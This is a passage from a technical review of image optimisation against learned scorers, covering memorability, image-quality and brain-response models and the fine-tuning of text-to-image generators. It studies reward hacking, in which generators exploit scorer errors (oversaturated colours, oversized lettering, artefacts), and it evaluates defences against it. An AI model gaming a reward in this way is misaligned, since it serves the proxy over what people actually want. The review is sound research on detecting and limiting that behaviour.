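Enlarging the object was the most obvious change in the MemNet versions, but it accounts for only a small part of their effect on recognition. Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this by training a new direction to increase object size, using a network that outlines objects. They chose values of $\alpha$ from -0.8 to 0.8 so that the objects grew about as much as in the MemNet versions. The log-odds of recognition rose by 0.11 per unit, or about 0.18 over the whole range, compared with 0.77 for the MemNet versions.

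Brightness, centring, colourfulness and roundness were also associated with better recognition, but none of them predicted it as well as $\alpha$. Because these features change together, the analysis cannot show which of them matter.

Nobody measured memory under stronger optimisation, at $\alpha = 0.5$ or beyond, so it is unknown where recognition would stop rising. BigGAN also cannot render realistic people, and Goetschalckx and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were among the more memorable things in photographs. The result therefore supports trusting MemNet's scores for small changes to pictures of objects and animals, but it does not show that they would remain reliable under a separate search for each picture or fine-tuning of the generator.

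### Aesthetics and emotion without the matching human test

Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated the procedure with AestheticsNet and with EmoNet, which they had trained to predict how positive an emotion a picture evokes. Both scores rose as intended, by 0.72 per unit of $\alpha$ for AestheticsNet and 0.44 for EmoNet. The AestheticsNet versions differed in lighting, colours and depth of field. Among the EmoNet versions, higher-scoring images often had bluer skies, and lower-scoring ones often had animals looking away from the camera.

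No one tested whether people found the aesthetic versions better-looking or the emotional ones more positive. AestheticsNet's score rose slightly more steeply than MemNet's, but this is no evidence of success, because the optimiser was directly increasing that score. AestheticsNet had also predicted ratings of the AVA photographs poorly, which was a good reason to test it on generated images.

Workers played the memory game with the aesthetic versions. The log-odds of recognition rose by about 0.29 between the lowest and highest values of $\alpha$, well under half the rise for the MemNet versions. This shows that moving through BigGAN's latent space towards a desirable quality does not always improve memory as much as moving towards a higher MemNet score. The game did not test whether AestheticsNet's scores for these pictures were right.

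### Kitchens generated to be memorable

*Modulating human memory for complex scenes with artificially generated images* (Kyle-Davidson, Bors and Evans, 2022) reports a second memory experiment, in which memorability was part of the generator's training. The scorer predicts a map of the regions that make people remember a scene. It was trained on 1,600 photographs of scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the parts they remembered. Training penalised the generator, MEMGAN, whenever the predicted map of a generated scene differed from a target map.

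They then generated pairs of kitchen pictures from the same random numbers, using a target map for high memorability for one picture and low memorability for the other. People watched a stream of these pictures, each shown for three seconds, and reported repeats. The hit rate was 0.45 for the high-memorability pictures and 0.39 for the low ones, a statistically significant difference. False alarms were also more common for the high-memorability pictures, at 0.20 against 0.16, but this difference was not significant.

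Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well people distinguish repeats from new pictures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve. With the average rates above, $d'$ is about 0.72 for both groups. On this calculation, people were no better at telling old pictures from new ones in the high-memorability group. They were just more willing to say that they had seen them before.

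Kyle-Davidson and colleagues regard the extra false alarms as an expected part of memorability. A picture that closely matches people's idea of a kitchen should be easier to store and also easier to "remember" by mistake, and memorable photographs in their training data showed the same pattern weakly. That seems reasonable as psychology, but the optimisation may have achieved nothing for someone who wants viewers to know whether they have seen a particular picture. The calculation can't settle this because it uses averages and an uncertain difference in false alarms, but it does show why hits alone are an incomplete test, including in *GANalyze*.

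Kyle-Davidson and colleagues also applied AMNet, an independent memorability scorer, to the kitchen images. On average, AMNet scored the high-memorability version of a pair higher, but its scores for individual images did not correlate significantly with people's hit rates. A scorer can therefore identify the more memorable group without being able to rank the images within it.

The researchers conclude that scorers that give each image a single number miss important parts of visual memory. Another explanation is that the pictures were too similar and the hit rates too noisy. Hit rates from two halves of the participants had a rank correlation of only 0.3, so even a good scorer would have had trouble predicting them.

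The human test used one strength of optimisation, which Kyle-Davidson and colleagues had chosen based on predicted scores in a smaller model. Stronger settings raised the predicted memorability of all the pictures but made the high and low groups harder to separate. It is unknown whether people would also have remembered those pictures better.

### Eleven quality measures with the same optimiser

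The experiments described above used one scorer at a time. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) optimised images for eleven measures and had people compare the results. These are full-reference measures, which rate an image by comparing it with the original. Most are hand-designed formulas, but LPIPS and DISTS compare the internal features that VGG, an image-classification network, computes for each image. The simplest measure, mean absolute error, averages the absolute differences between corresponding pixels.

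Ding and colleagues first screened 17 measures. For each one, they adjusted the pixels of a compressed photograph to raise its predicted similarity to the original. The score improved substantially every time, but for several measures the final image looked worse than the compressed photograph. They explain that these measures discard information, so very different images can score nearly the same as the original. The search can therefore end at one of those images instead of the original.

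For the main experiment they kept eleven measures suitable for optimisation and trained one network per measure for each of four tasks, 44 networks in all. The tasks were removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and compressing large ones. When they compared the networks for each task on every measure, 43 of the 44 came first on the measure they had optimised. Weak optimisation therefore can't explain the poor results that followed.

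For each of 20 test photographs, 25 people compared pairs of the resulting images beside the original and chose the better one. Images optimised for LPIPS and DISTS did best in every task except noise removal, where MS-SSIM (a version of SSIM that works at several scales) and mean absolute error did best. Many of the other measures produced worse images than mean absolute error. Every network had first been trained on absolute error, so switching to one of those measures gave worse results than continuing with the cruder absolute error.

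This would have been hard to predict from the measures' results on existing test sets. For each measure, the table gives its rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard set of artificially damaged photographs, and its agreement with people on the optimised images. Agreement is the average share of human votes that went to the image the measure rated better, so guessing would give about 0.5.

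| Measure | Rank correlation on TID2013 | Agreement: noise removal | Agreement: blur removal | Agreement: enlargement | Agreement: compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.889 | 0.518 | 0.470 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| FSIM | 0.851 | 0.522 | 0.490 | 0.525 | 0.563 |
| DISTS | 0.830 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.704 | 0.833 |
| GMSD | 0.823 | 0.417 | 0.454 | 0.469 | 0.567 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.816 | 0.623 | 0.568 | 0.655 | 0.665 |
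| NLPD | 0.808 | 0.622 | 0.514 | 0.629 | 0.652 |
| MAD | 0.740 | 0.624 | 0.671 | 0.681 | 0.651 |
| CW-SSIM | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.584 | 0.496 |
| LPIPS | 0.670 | 0.657 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.834 |
| VIF | 0.654 | 0.589 | 0.607 | 0.655 | 0.540 |

In this test, TID2013 results were a poor guide to which measure to optimise. VSI has the highest correlation on TID2013 but matches human judgements of the optimised images at close to the chance rate, whereas LPIPS, which is second from the bottom on TID2013, matches them about as well as any measure here.

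The visible faults also support the argument that search finds the errors of the particular scorer. VSI, FSIM and GMSD depend heavily on the strength of local edges, and networks trained to optimise them produced false ripples around real edges. VIF led to exaggerated contrast, and MAD to scattered white dots. GMSD ignores local brightness, and the images denoised using it were too dark. Ding and colleagues caution that the exact faults depend on the starting point, the network and the training method.

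This is the strongest evidence in the section that good performance on ordinary test images does not carry over to optimisation. It applies less directly to scorers such as MemNet, because Ding and colleagues' networks restored real photographs and the measures compared the output with the original. On the other hand, the networks had no pretrained generator to keep the output looking natural, which may be one reason the faults were so much worse than in *GANalyze*.

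### Images optimised for brain responses

Neuroscientists have run similar experiments with a different kind of scorer, the encoding model, which predicts how strongly a neuron or brain region responds to a picture. They can check the prediction by showing the picture and recording the response.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network to design images for chosen sites in V4, a visual area of the primate brain. The images made the targeted sites fire more strongly than natural stimuli do. The search achieved its aim outside the range of ordinary responses, although Bashivan and colleagues describe the control as imperfect.

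Later work suggests that encoding models are nonetheless much less accurate on such images. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, analysed V4 recordings from three macaques that had seen both naturalistic scenes and abstract patterns made by optimisation. They fitted models based on a standard network to the responses to naturalistic scenes. For new scenes of that kind, the correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85% of sites. For the optimised patterns, it was above 0.6 at only 38% of sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

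Noisy recordings are unlikely to be the main reason, because Ren and Bashivan included only sites that responded consistently to repeated images. The patterns were also at least partly predictable, since a model fitted to responses to some of them predicted others better, but that model failed almost completely on the naturalistic scenes.

These findings are compatible with Bashivan and colleagues' success. A search can raise a neuron's response using only a direction that works on average, but the model must also be accurate among the optimised images to predict which of two will have the stronger effect. AMNet's results on the generated kitchens showed a similar gap between shifting the average effect and ranking individual images.

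In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images or synthetically generated images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested people's brain responses to images. They trained encoding models to predict these responses, using brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. For three brain regions, which respond mainly to faces, bodies and written words, they selected the 40 photographs with the highest predicted response from a collection of 72,000. They also used a version of BigGAN to generate 40 images with a high predicted response. For comparison, they prepared photographs and generated images with an average predicted response.

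Six new people viewed the images in a scanner. In all three regions, the images with high predicted responses produced stronger responses than the average ones, whether photographed or generated. But the generated images did not do significantly better than the best photographs in the face and body regions, and they did worse in the word region. Most of the generated images for that region showed things that usually carry text, such as bottles and speedometers, but the text was illegible. Choosing the top one in 1,800 photographs from a large collection therefore worked at least as well as searching a latent space, without the risk of leaving the training data.

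Gu and colleagues also report a larger effect where the encoding model was more accurate. This is plausible, but it partly follows from the analysis, because they measured accuracy on the same scans they used to compare high and average images. A model that predicts those responses well must separate the two groups.

A second session used images tailored to each participant's face region. These images did not produce a significantly stronger response in that region than images tailored to other people. In several face regions further along the visual pathway, however, the generated tailored images did produce a significantly stronger response than those tailored to others. With six participants, small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

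*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* makes a stricter comparison. It describes images synthesised to keep a neuron active while differing from the picture that excites it most. As controls, the researchers altered that picture in random directions, keeping it closer to the original than the synthesised images were. The controls produced only about 55% of the activity. *GANalyze* has no random-direction control, although its object-size and aesthetic versions partly serve that purpose.

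Images can also be optimised without a learned scorer. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, the researchers showed images to monkeys, recorded a neuron's firing rate and gave that rate to the optimiser, which proposed the next set of images. The search can still exploit noise in the recordings, but it can't exploit a model's errors because no model stands in for the neuron. However, the animal has to view every candidate image. Using this method for human memory or taste would mean collecting new responses at each step, which scorers are meant to avoid.

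### When models predict both the change and its effect

Some studies of optimised images did not test them on people. Kyle-Davidson and colleagues mention earlier work that edited photographs and generated faces to be more memorable, in which the only evidence of success was a change in predicted memorability. *Unveiling Neural Mechanisms of Memorability* (Han, Jahanian and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to alter the pictures and another to predict the effect on the brain.

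The study reconstructed photographs with a generator, moved them through its latent space to raise or lower MemNet's score, and passed 102 of them to an encoding model that predicts brain responses. When the score went up, the predicted response rose in regions for faces and bodies and in the amygdala, and fell in regions for places. The study then generated images to maximise the predicted response of a region and scored their memorability. No one played a memory game with either set of images or viewed them in a scanner.

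The two directions agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than it looks because MemNet and the encoding model both learned from photographs and both build on image-classification networks. If enlarging a face raises both outputs, the models will agree even where neither a person's memory nor the brain response changes. There is also reason for caution about the encoding model. In an earlier version of the study, *Exploring Brain Responses to Memorability-Controlled Generated Images* (2024), Han and colleagues checked whether its predictions matched the recorded responses equally well for the original photographs and their reconstructions. This held for only five of the eight people, and they left out the other three.

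Han and colleagues checked their predictions against existing brain scans of 15 people who had viewed 78 pairs of similar images, with one image in each pair more memorable than the other. Several higher visual areas responded more strongly to the more memorable image, as predicted. The amygdala, where the models had predicted a clear rise, showed practically no difference, and the one place-related region they list showed a drop that was not significant. The people scanned had not viewed the altered pictures, so the scans can support a general link between memorability and brain response, but they cannot show that raising MemNet's score made the pictures more memorable or changed the brain's response to them.

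## What happens when a generator is trained against a scorer

Fine-tuning changes the generator itself, whereas the latent search in *GANalyze* leaves it fixed. After a few thousand updates, a generator may routinely produce images that it almost never made before and that are unlike any in the scorer's training data.

### How training changes what a generator makes

Many of the reinforcement-learning methods that followed DDPO (2023) use a variant called GRPO, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, also take as their starting point. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt and compares each image's score $R_i$ with the others:

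$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

Each update makes images with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. Because $A_i$ depends only on how an image compares with others in its group, trivial differences in score can have large effects. Suppose four nearly identical images score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same values that scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would give. If the differences of 0.001 are noise in the scorer, the generator learns from that noise as strongly as it would from real differences of 0.1.

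With $\pi(x)$ for the probability that the original generator makes image $x$, and $\beta$ for the strength of the divergence penalty that keeps the generator close to its original state, training would ideally end with

$$\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)} = \frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_1) - R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the original generator makes one image a thousand times as often as another. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rarer image becomes equally common if it scores 0.69 higher. With $\beta = 0.01$, an advantage of 0.07 is enough. Without any penalty, only the highest-scoring images would remain, however rare they were originally.

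Training against a scorer can make rare kinds of images more common, which can be useful. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects and then tested it on prompts for ten. The original generator produced the right number of objects 1% of the time, and training without a penalty raised this to 28%. If a scorer overrates some rare kind of image, training can make that kind common in the same way.

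### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of what different scorers do to a generator. They trained Janus-Pro, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

- HPS, the preference model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt
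- HPS and Grounding DINO together

During training, Hong and colleagues also tracked scores that they were not optimising. With HPS as the reward, HPS and the LAION predictor's Aesthetic Score rose, while the detector's score and ORM fell. With either the detector or ORM as the reward, the optimised score rose, while HPS, Aesthetic Score and DeQA fell. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise under any reward. Combining the rewards gave steadier but smaller gains. The HPS run is plotted only up to step 1,200, because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

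The images changed in ways that fit each reward. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not fix this. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes with the object in the middle, which makes the object easy to detect.

Under all four rewards, the images also had artefacts, including impossible tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a universal failure of current rewards, but it is less clear that training caused the artefacts. Scores from their own artefact scorer, which they built later, did not meaningfully improve during any of the runs. This suggests that training failed to remove the faults, but it does not show that the original Janus-Pro made fewer of them.

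Their results on WISE, a benchmark on which the language model GPT-4o rates the images, complicate the picture further.

| Reward in training | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
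| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Training the small model on each reward improved all its ratings, including realism. The clearest case of reward hacking is the large model trained on HPS, whose images became better-looking but less realistic and slightly less faithful to their prompts. A weak generator may have more room for real improvement before further score gains come from exploiting the scorer's errors.

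All of these ratings come from other models. GPT-4o agreed poorly with expert rankings in Ge and colleagues' test, so its realism ratings are only moderately strong evidence. Hong and colleagues do not report asking people to compare the trained generators with the original.

### What people thought of a generator trained to write

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did collect human judgements in *GDRO*. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to put requested words into its pictures, using a score based on how accurately a text-reading program could read the words. Flow-GRPO, which adapts GRPO to generators of this type, raised the score from 0.58 to 0.87 and, after more training, to 0.95. Their own method, GDRO, reached 0.87.

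For each of 20 sets of four images, 21 people then chose the image with the most accurate text, the image that best fitted the prompt and the image of the highest quality. They could also call the three trained generators tied. The table shows the percentage of votes.

| Generator | Text-reading score | Most accurate text | Best fit to prompt | Highest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9 | 26.7 | 33.1 |
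| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 17.9 |
| Flow-GRPO, trained longer | 0.95 | 6.2 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Tie between trained generators | | 82.6 | 13.8 | 7.1 |

Training improved the text, since almost nobody picked the original generator for accuracy. But raising the score from 0.87 to 0.95 made little visible difference to the text, while the trained generator's share of quality votes fell by more than half. At 0.95, people chose the original for quality about four times as often as the trained generator.

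The pictures suggest why. Flow-GRPO made the words larger and more upright, which makes them easier for a text-reading program to read, until they crowded out everything else and, in one case, turned a map into a giant banner. The program had also given only 0.50 to a GDRO image whose slanted text people could read correctly, so its errors favoured big, straight lettering.

The study is small, and each percentage depends on which other images were in the set. The two Flow-GRPO versions may have split some votes, but even their combined share for quality, 26%, is below the original's 33%.

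This failure also differs from a scorer misjudging unfamiliar images. The text-reading score was not designed to measure overall quality, and it still measured the text roughly correctly. Similarly, the detector score used to train Janus-Pro did not reward pretty colours. HPS is a better test of the argument about unfamiliar images because it is designed to predict which image people prefer overall.

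Wang and colleagues tried to turn the decline into a number by combining the text score $r$ with $\hat{u}$, the average of three ratings by UnifiedReward:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2.$$

This corrected score falls from 0.548 to 0.481 when Flow-GRPO trains for longer, so it moves in the same direction as the quality votes. But the original generator scores only 0.449, even though people liked its pictures far more. The correction therefore seems too weak to replace a human test, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a guide to the trend rather than a precise measure.

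A second run, with GenEval as the reward, shows how the choice of prompts can hide the damage. The images lost most of their detail and became almost flat drawings, yet UnifiedReward's rating of how well they matched their prompts rose from 3.30 to 3.45. GenEval's prompts name only objects and their attributes, so a bare drawing of a red umbrella and a green cow fully satisfies a prompt that asks for them.

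### Which scorers notice artefacts

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of generated images to test whether scorers penalise artefacts. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators found an artefact in only one. A scorer got 1 if it gave the clean image the higher score, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it gave the faulty image the higher score, so guessing would average 0.5. The table lists the training images described earlier, where known.

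| Scorer | Images it learned from | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Generated | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | Not given | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Grounding DINO | Not given | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | Not given | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | Mostly generated, some photographs | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| DeQA | Not given | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
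| Aesthetic Score | Generated (version 1) or mixed (version 2) | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | Not given | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |

With 202 pairs and no ties, a scorer that guessed at random would have an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall within that range, so their results can't be distinguished from guessing, while Aesthetic Score and MANIQA fall slightly below it. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS scored the faulty picture higher (0.290) than the clean one (0.227).

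The comparison can't show that scorers trained on photographs miss artefacts. MANIQA and DeQA come from a field that developed around photographs, but Hong and colleagues do not specify which images their versions were trained on. Aesthetic Score was trained at least partly on generated images. Of the two scorers known to have been trained mainly on generated images, one did best in the table and the other did about as well as DeQA.

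The scorers also differ in what they measure. MANIQA rates technical quality, so it isn't clearly wrong if it scores a sharp picture of a three-armed man above a blurred picture of a normal one. A fair test of the training data would use the same network, trained to measure the same thing, and change only the images.

Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 71% of pairs, but when the scores differed, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. UnifiedReward did equally well on the pairs it did not tie. A tie does not push the generator to add or remove an artefact. A scorer that rates the faulty image higher is worse, because training on it can make the fault more common.

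### Whether training scorers on generated images solves the problem

Training scorers on generated images makes such images more familiar to them, and ELIQ's results on ordinary generated images suggested that this helps. But HPS had learned mostly from generated images, and Janus-Pro still reached higher HPS scores through oversaturated colours.

One reason is that the scorer may be older than the generator. The second version of HPS dates from 2023 and Janus-Pro from 2025, so the HPS dataset can't include any of Janus-Pro's images. A scorer trained on images from older generators may fail on images from the one now in training, much as LIQE failed on newer generators.

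Adding Janus-Pro's images to the dataset would only partly fix this, because they would come from the generator before training. If by step 1,000 the generator produces colours more vivid than in any image that people compared, the scorer has to extrapolate again. Developers would have to collect new human choices at intervals during training and refit the scorer each time. That would address the cause directly, but it would also bring back much of the human judging that scorers are supposed to replace.

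Unfamiliarity with the generator is only part of the explanation, however. In *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, Kim and Sim used four reward-gradient methods to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the second version of HPS, which is newer than the model. On DrawBench, a standard set of prompts, two of the methods raised HPS but slightly lowered PickScore, from 21.02 to 20.96 and 20.98. The other two raised HPS much more, and also raised PickScore and ImageReward. A large gain in score therefore does not necessarily mean more hacking, at least as measured by other scorers.

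The labels matter as well as the images. If people often prefer a vivid picture with a bad hand to a dull picture with a good one, the scorer could learn to weight colour more heavily than hands, even if its training images include plenty of bad hands.

A more ambitious approach builds the scorer out of a generator. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on about 800,000 pairs from the HPSv3 dataset to make a scorer called DiNa-LRM. It works on the compressed representation that the generator uses internally, so the image doesn't need decoding first. It also accepts noisy versions of an image, because a diffusion network has learned to process noise.

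Noise makes a preference less certain, and Liu and colleagues build this into the training. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the scores of the preferred and rejected images, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r^+ - r^-}{\sqrt{2\,(2\sigma^2 + 0.01)}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A score gap of 0.2 means a 92% preference for clean images, but only 58% when $\sigma = 0.5$. To score a finished picture, DiNa-LRM can combine features from several noise levels.

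This might make the score less sensitive to tiny pixel patterns, since added noise blurs them. The network should also be well suited to the kind of images its own generator makes. But DiNa-LRM still depends on the choices in the HPSv3 dataset to learn which images people prefer. A generator and a scorer that share a network could also share blind spots. Liu and colleagues report accuracy competitive with the best vision-language scorers, using a fraction of the computation, and faster training of generators. Neither result shows whether people would like what a generator produces after long training against DiNa-LRM.

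### Penalties for leaving the original generator

The penalty described above is the standard defence. It keeps the generator to the kinds of images on which the scorer has some track record, but it also discourages good images that the original generator rarely made. He and colleagues measured this drawback by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. The table also gives three scores not used in training, and the average difference between images made from the same prompt.

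| Training | GenEval | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.63 | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Ordinary penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), no division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

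Without a penalty, the GenEval score rose to 0.95 but the HPSv3 score fell by almost a third. The ordinary penalty prevented that fall, but GenEval then rose much less. Removing the division in GRPO's formula keeps it from inflating tiny score differences, but this helped only slightly.

He and colleagues designed GARDO to avoid the trade-off by penalising only suspicious images. For each image, GARDO calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the optimised score, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 95% of the batch on GenEval but an average of only 30% on the other two gets a difference of 0.65, which would fall to 0.15 if that average were 80%. The penalty initially applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences, and this share adjusts during training.

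Two other changes encourage exploration. GARDO regularly replaces the original generator with a recent copy of the one in training, so that the penalty doesn't limit the generator permanently. It also gives above-average images a larger reward if they differ from the others in their group.

The method recovers the full gain in GenEval and removes most of the fall in HPSv3. HPSv3 and PickScore still end slightly below the original, so "without reward hacking" in the paper's subtitle overstates the result a little. An image can also escape the penalty if Aesthetic Score and ImageReward share the optimised scorer's error, because the difference then stays small. This is a real risk with artefacts, since Aesthetic Score rated the faulty image higher in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs. Once recent copies have replaced the original many times, the penalty also no longer limits how far the generator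 moves in total.

For GARDO, He and colleagues confirmed the gains only with other scorers and reported no human test. They list five scorers as unseen, but they used two of these, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, to guide the penalty, so the table omits those two.

GDRO takes a different route and trains only on images from the original generator. Wang and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and scored them once, before training began. For each image they then compared how well the new generator and the original could undo added noise:

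$$s = -\beta\left(\lVert v - v_{\text{new}}\rVert^2 - \lVert v - v_{\text{original}}\rVert^2\right).$$

Here $v$ is the correct prediction for the noisy image, and $v_{\text{new}}$ and $v_{\text{original}}$ are the new and original generators' predictions. A high $s$ roughly means that the new generator is more likely than the original to make the image. Training adjusts the generator until the order and spacing of the $s$ values match those of the scores.

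The scorer thus never scores images from a half-trained generator, which makes GDRO somewhat like best-of-N with the result built into the weights. But the generator can still overshoot by, for example, making lettering larger than in any of the scored images, which it may learn to do if larger lettering scored higher in every group. Wang and colleagues found that the corrected score eventually fell for GDRO too, and they acknowledge that the method does not fully prevent reward hacking.

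Human ratings give GDRO some support. When both methods had a text-reading score of 0.87, GDRO won about twice as many quality votes as Flow-GRPO. Nobody tested GDRO with human raters at a score of 0.95, where Flow-GRPO did worst.

### Flattening the score

Kim and Sim treat reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack. On this view, training with a reward-gradient method can lead the generator to add something like an adversarial perturbation, a pattern that raises the score without improving the image.

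Their remedy replaces the score of an image with the lowest score in its immediate neighbourhood:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert < \rho} r(x + \epsilon) \approx r\!\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert}\right).$$

In practice, flattening the score means moving the image a small step in the direction that lowers the score and computing the training gradient there. Suppose one image scores 9 but drops to 4 after a slight change, while another scores 7 and nearby images also score about 7. The ordinary score favours the first image, but the flattened score favours the second. Kim and Sim apply the same idea to the generator's weights, looking for improvements that remain after a small unfavourable change to the weights.

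The premise was checked by measuring sharpness, which is how far the score could fall within a small neighbourhood, during a training run on HPS. Sharpness correlated at -0.80 with PickScore and -0.67 with ImageReward. These correlations are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that sharpness caused the decline, because quantities that both drift during training will often correlate.

Flattening raised all three scores in nearly every comparison. In one run with AlignProp, a reward-gradient method, HPS ended at 32.0 with flattening and 24.9 without it, and PickScore at 21.5 and 20.2. The large gain in HPS is surprising because flattening is designed to restrain the optimiser. It suggests that flattening also made training more effective, in which case reduced hacking isn't the only reason the other scores improved.

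Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare images from training with and without flattening, using two larger generators and two training methods. The images from training with flattening won 57% to 65% of the votes for appearance and 57% to 68% for fit to the prompt. Kim and Sim call the study too small for firm conclusions. Both sets of images came from trained generators, so the study cannot show that people liked the trained generators more than the originals.

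Flattening should work best against narrow errors that depend on a precise pattern of pixels. HPS's bias towards saturated colours is probably a broad error, since making a picture slightly less vivid would barely lower the picture's score. The flattened score would then be almost as wrong as the original.

### Keeping latents Gaussian

Some defences apply not to fine-tuning but to latent search, which adjusts the generator's initial random noise to raise a score. *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) studies this kind of search. For the generator FLUX, the noise consists of 65,536 numbers. FLUX learned to work from numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution. A long search can change them so much that they no longer resemble such draws, and the picture then degrades.

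Their penalty checks two properties. The first is whether the numbers have the right averages when raised to various powers. For a standard normal distribution, the numbers should average 0, their squares 1 and their fourth powers 3. If $m$ is the actual average for the power $n$ and $\mu$ is the correct one, the penalty is

$$\Big|\,|m|^{1/n} - \mu^{1/n}\,\Big|.$$

Numbers with the right averages can still form a regular pattern, such as stripes. The second part of the penalty therefore uses a Fourier transform, which splits the sequence into frequencies. Independent noise has roughly equal strength across the frequencies, whereas a regular pattern concentrates its strength in a few. Hwang and colleagues compare the average strength in groups of 16 frequencies with the value expected for pure noise. In their example of a generated car, the picture was clean only when the noise passed both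 checks.

This keeps the search within the region where the generator works properly, which should prevent many visible faults, but it doesn't make the scorer more accurate there. Hwang and colleagues highlight higher scores on their metrics, which don't necessarily mean that people prefer the pictures. The method also offers no direct protection during fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights and leaves the noise Gaussian.

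### Adding more scorers

Hong and colleagues address artefacts by adding a scorer for them, ArtifactReward. Its score is the probability that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. To improve the scorer without retraining the model, they used an automatic procedure that repeatedly rewrote the question, guided by the model's mistakes on about 200 labelled images, and kept the wording that best separated clean images from faulty ones. The improved wording names specific problems, such as blending errors and odd lighting, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate surrealism.

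ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, an accuracy of 0.80. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Hong and colleagues do not say whether the images used to tune the question were separate from the test pairs.

Adding it to the reward raised WISE's realism rating for Janus-Pro in every setting. For the large model trained on HPS, realism rose from 0.47 to 0.66, above the original's 0.55. The aesthetics rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less vivid. Hong and colleagues also found that this model's faithfulness rose from 0.85 to 1.07 on a separate benchmark.

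Again, only other models confirmed these gains. ArtifactReward and the WISE judge are both vision-language models answering questions about realism, so they may share some errors. ArtifactReward is also now part of the reward, so training can exploit it like any other scorer. It was wrong about 39 of the 202 pairs before any generator was trained against it.

Ba and colleagues combine several scorers more selectively. They first measured how often each scorer predicted human choices, and found rates of 60% for CLIP, 73% for HPS and about 88% for both ICT and HP. During training, a vision-language model checks for early signs of collapse that the researchers have linked to particular scorers. When it detects them, it removes the scorer responsible and restores the generator to an earlier checkpoint.

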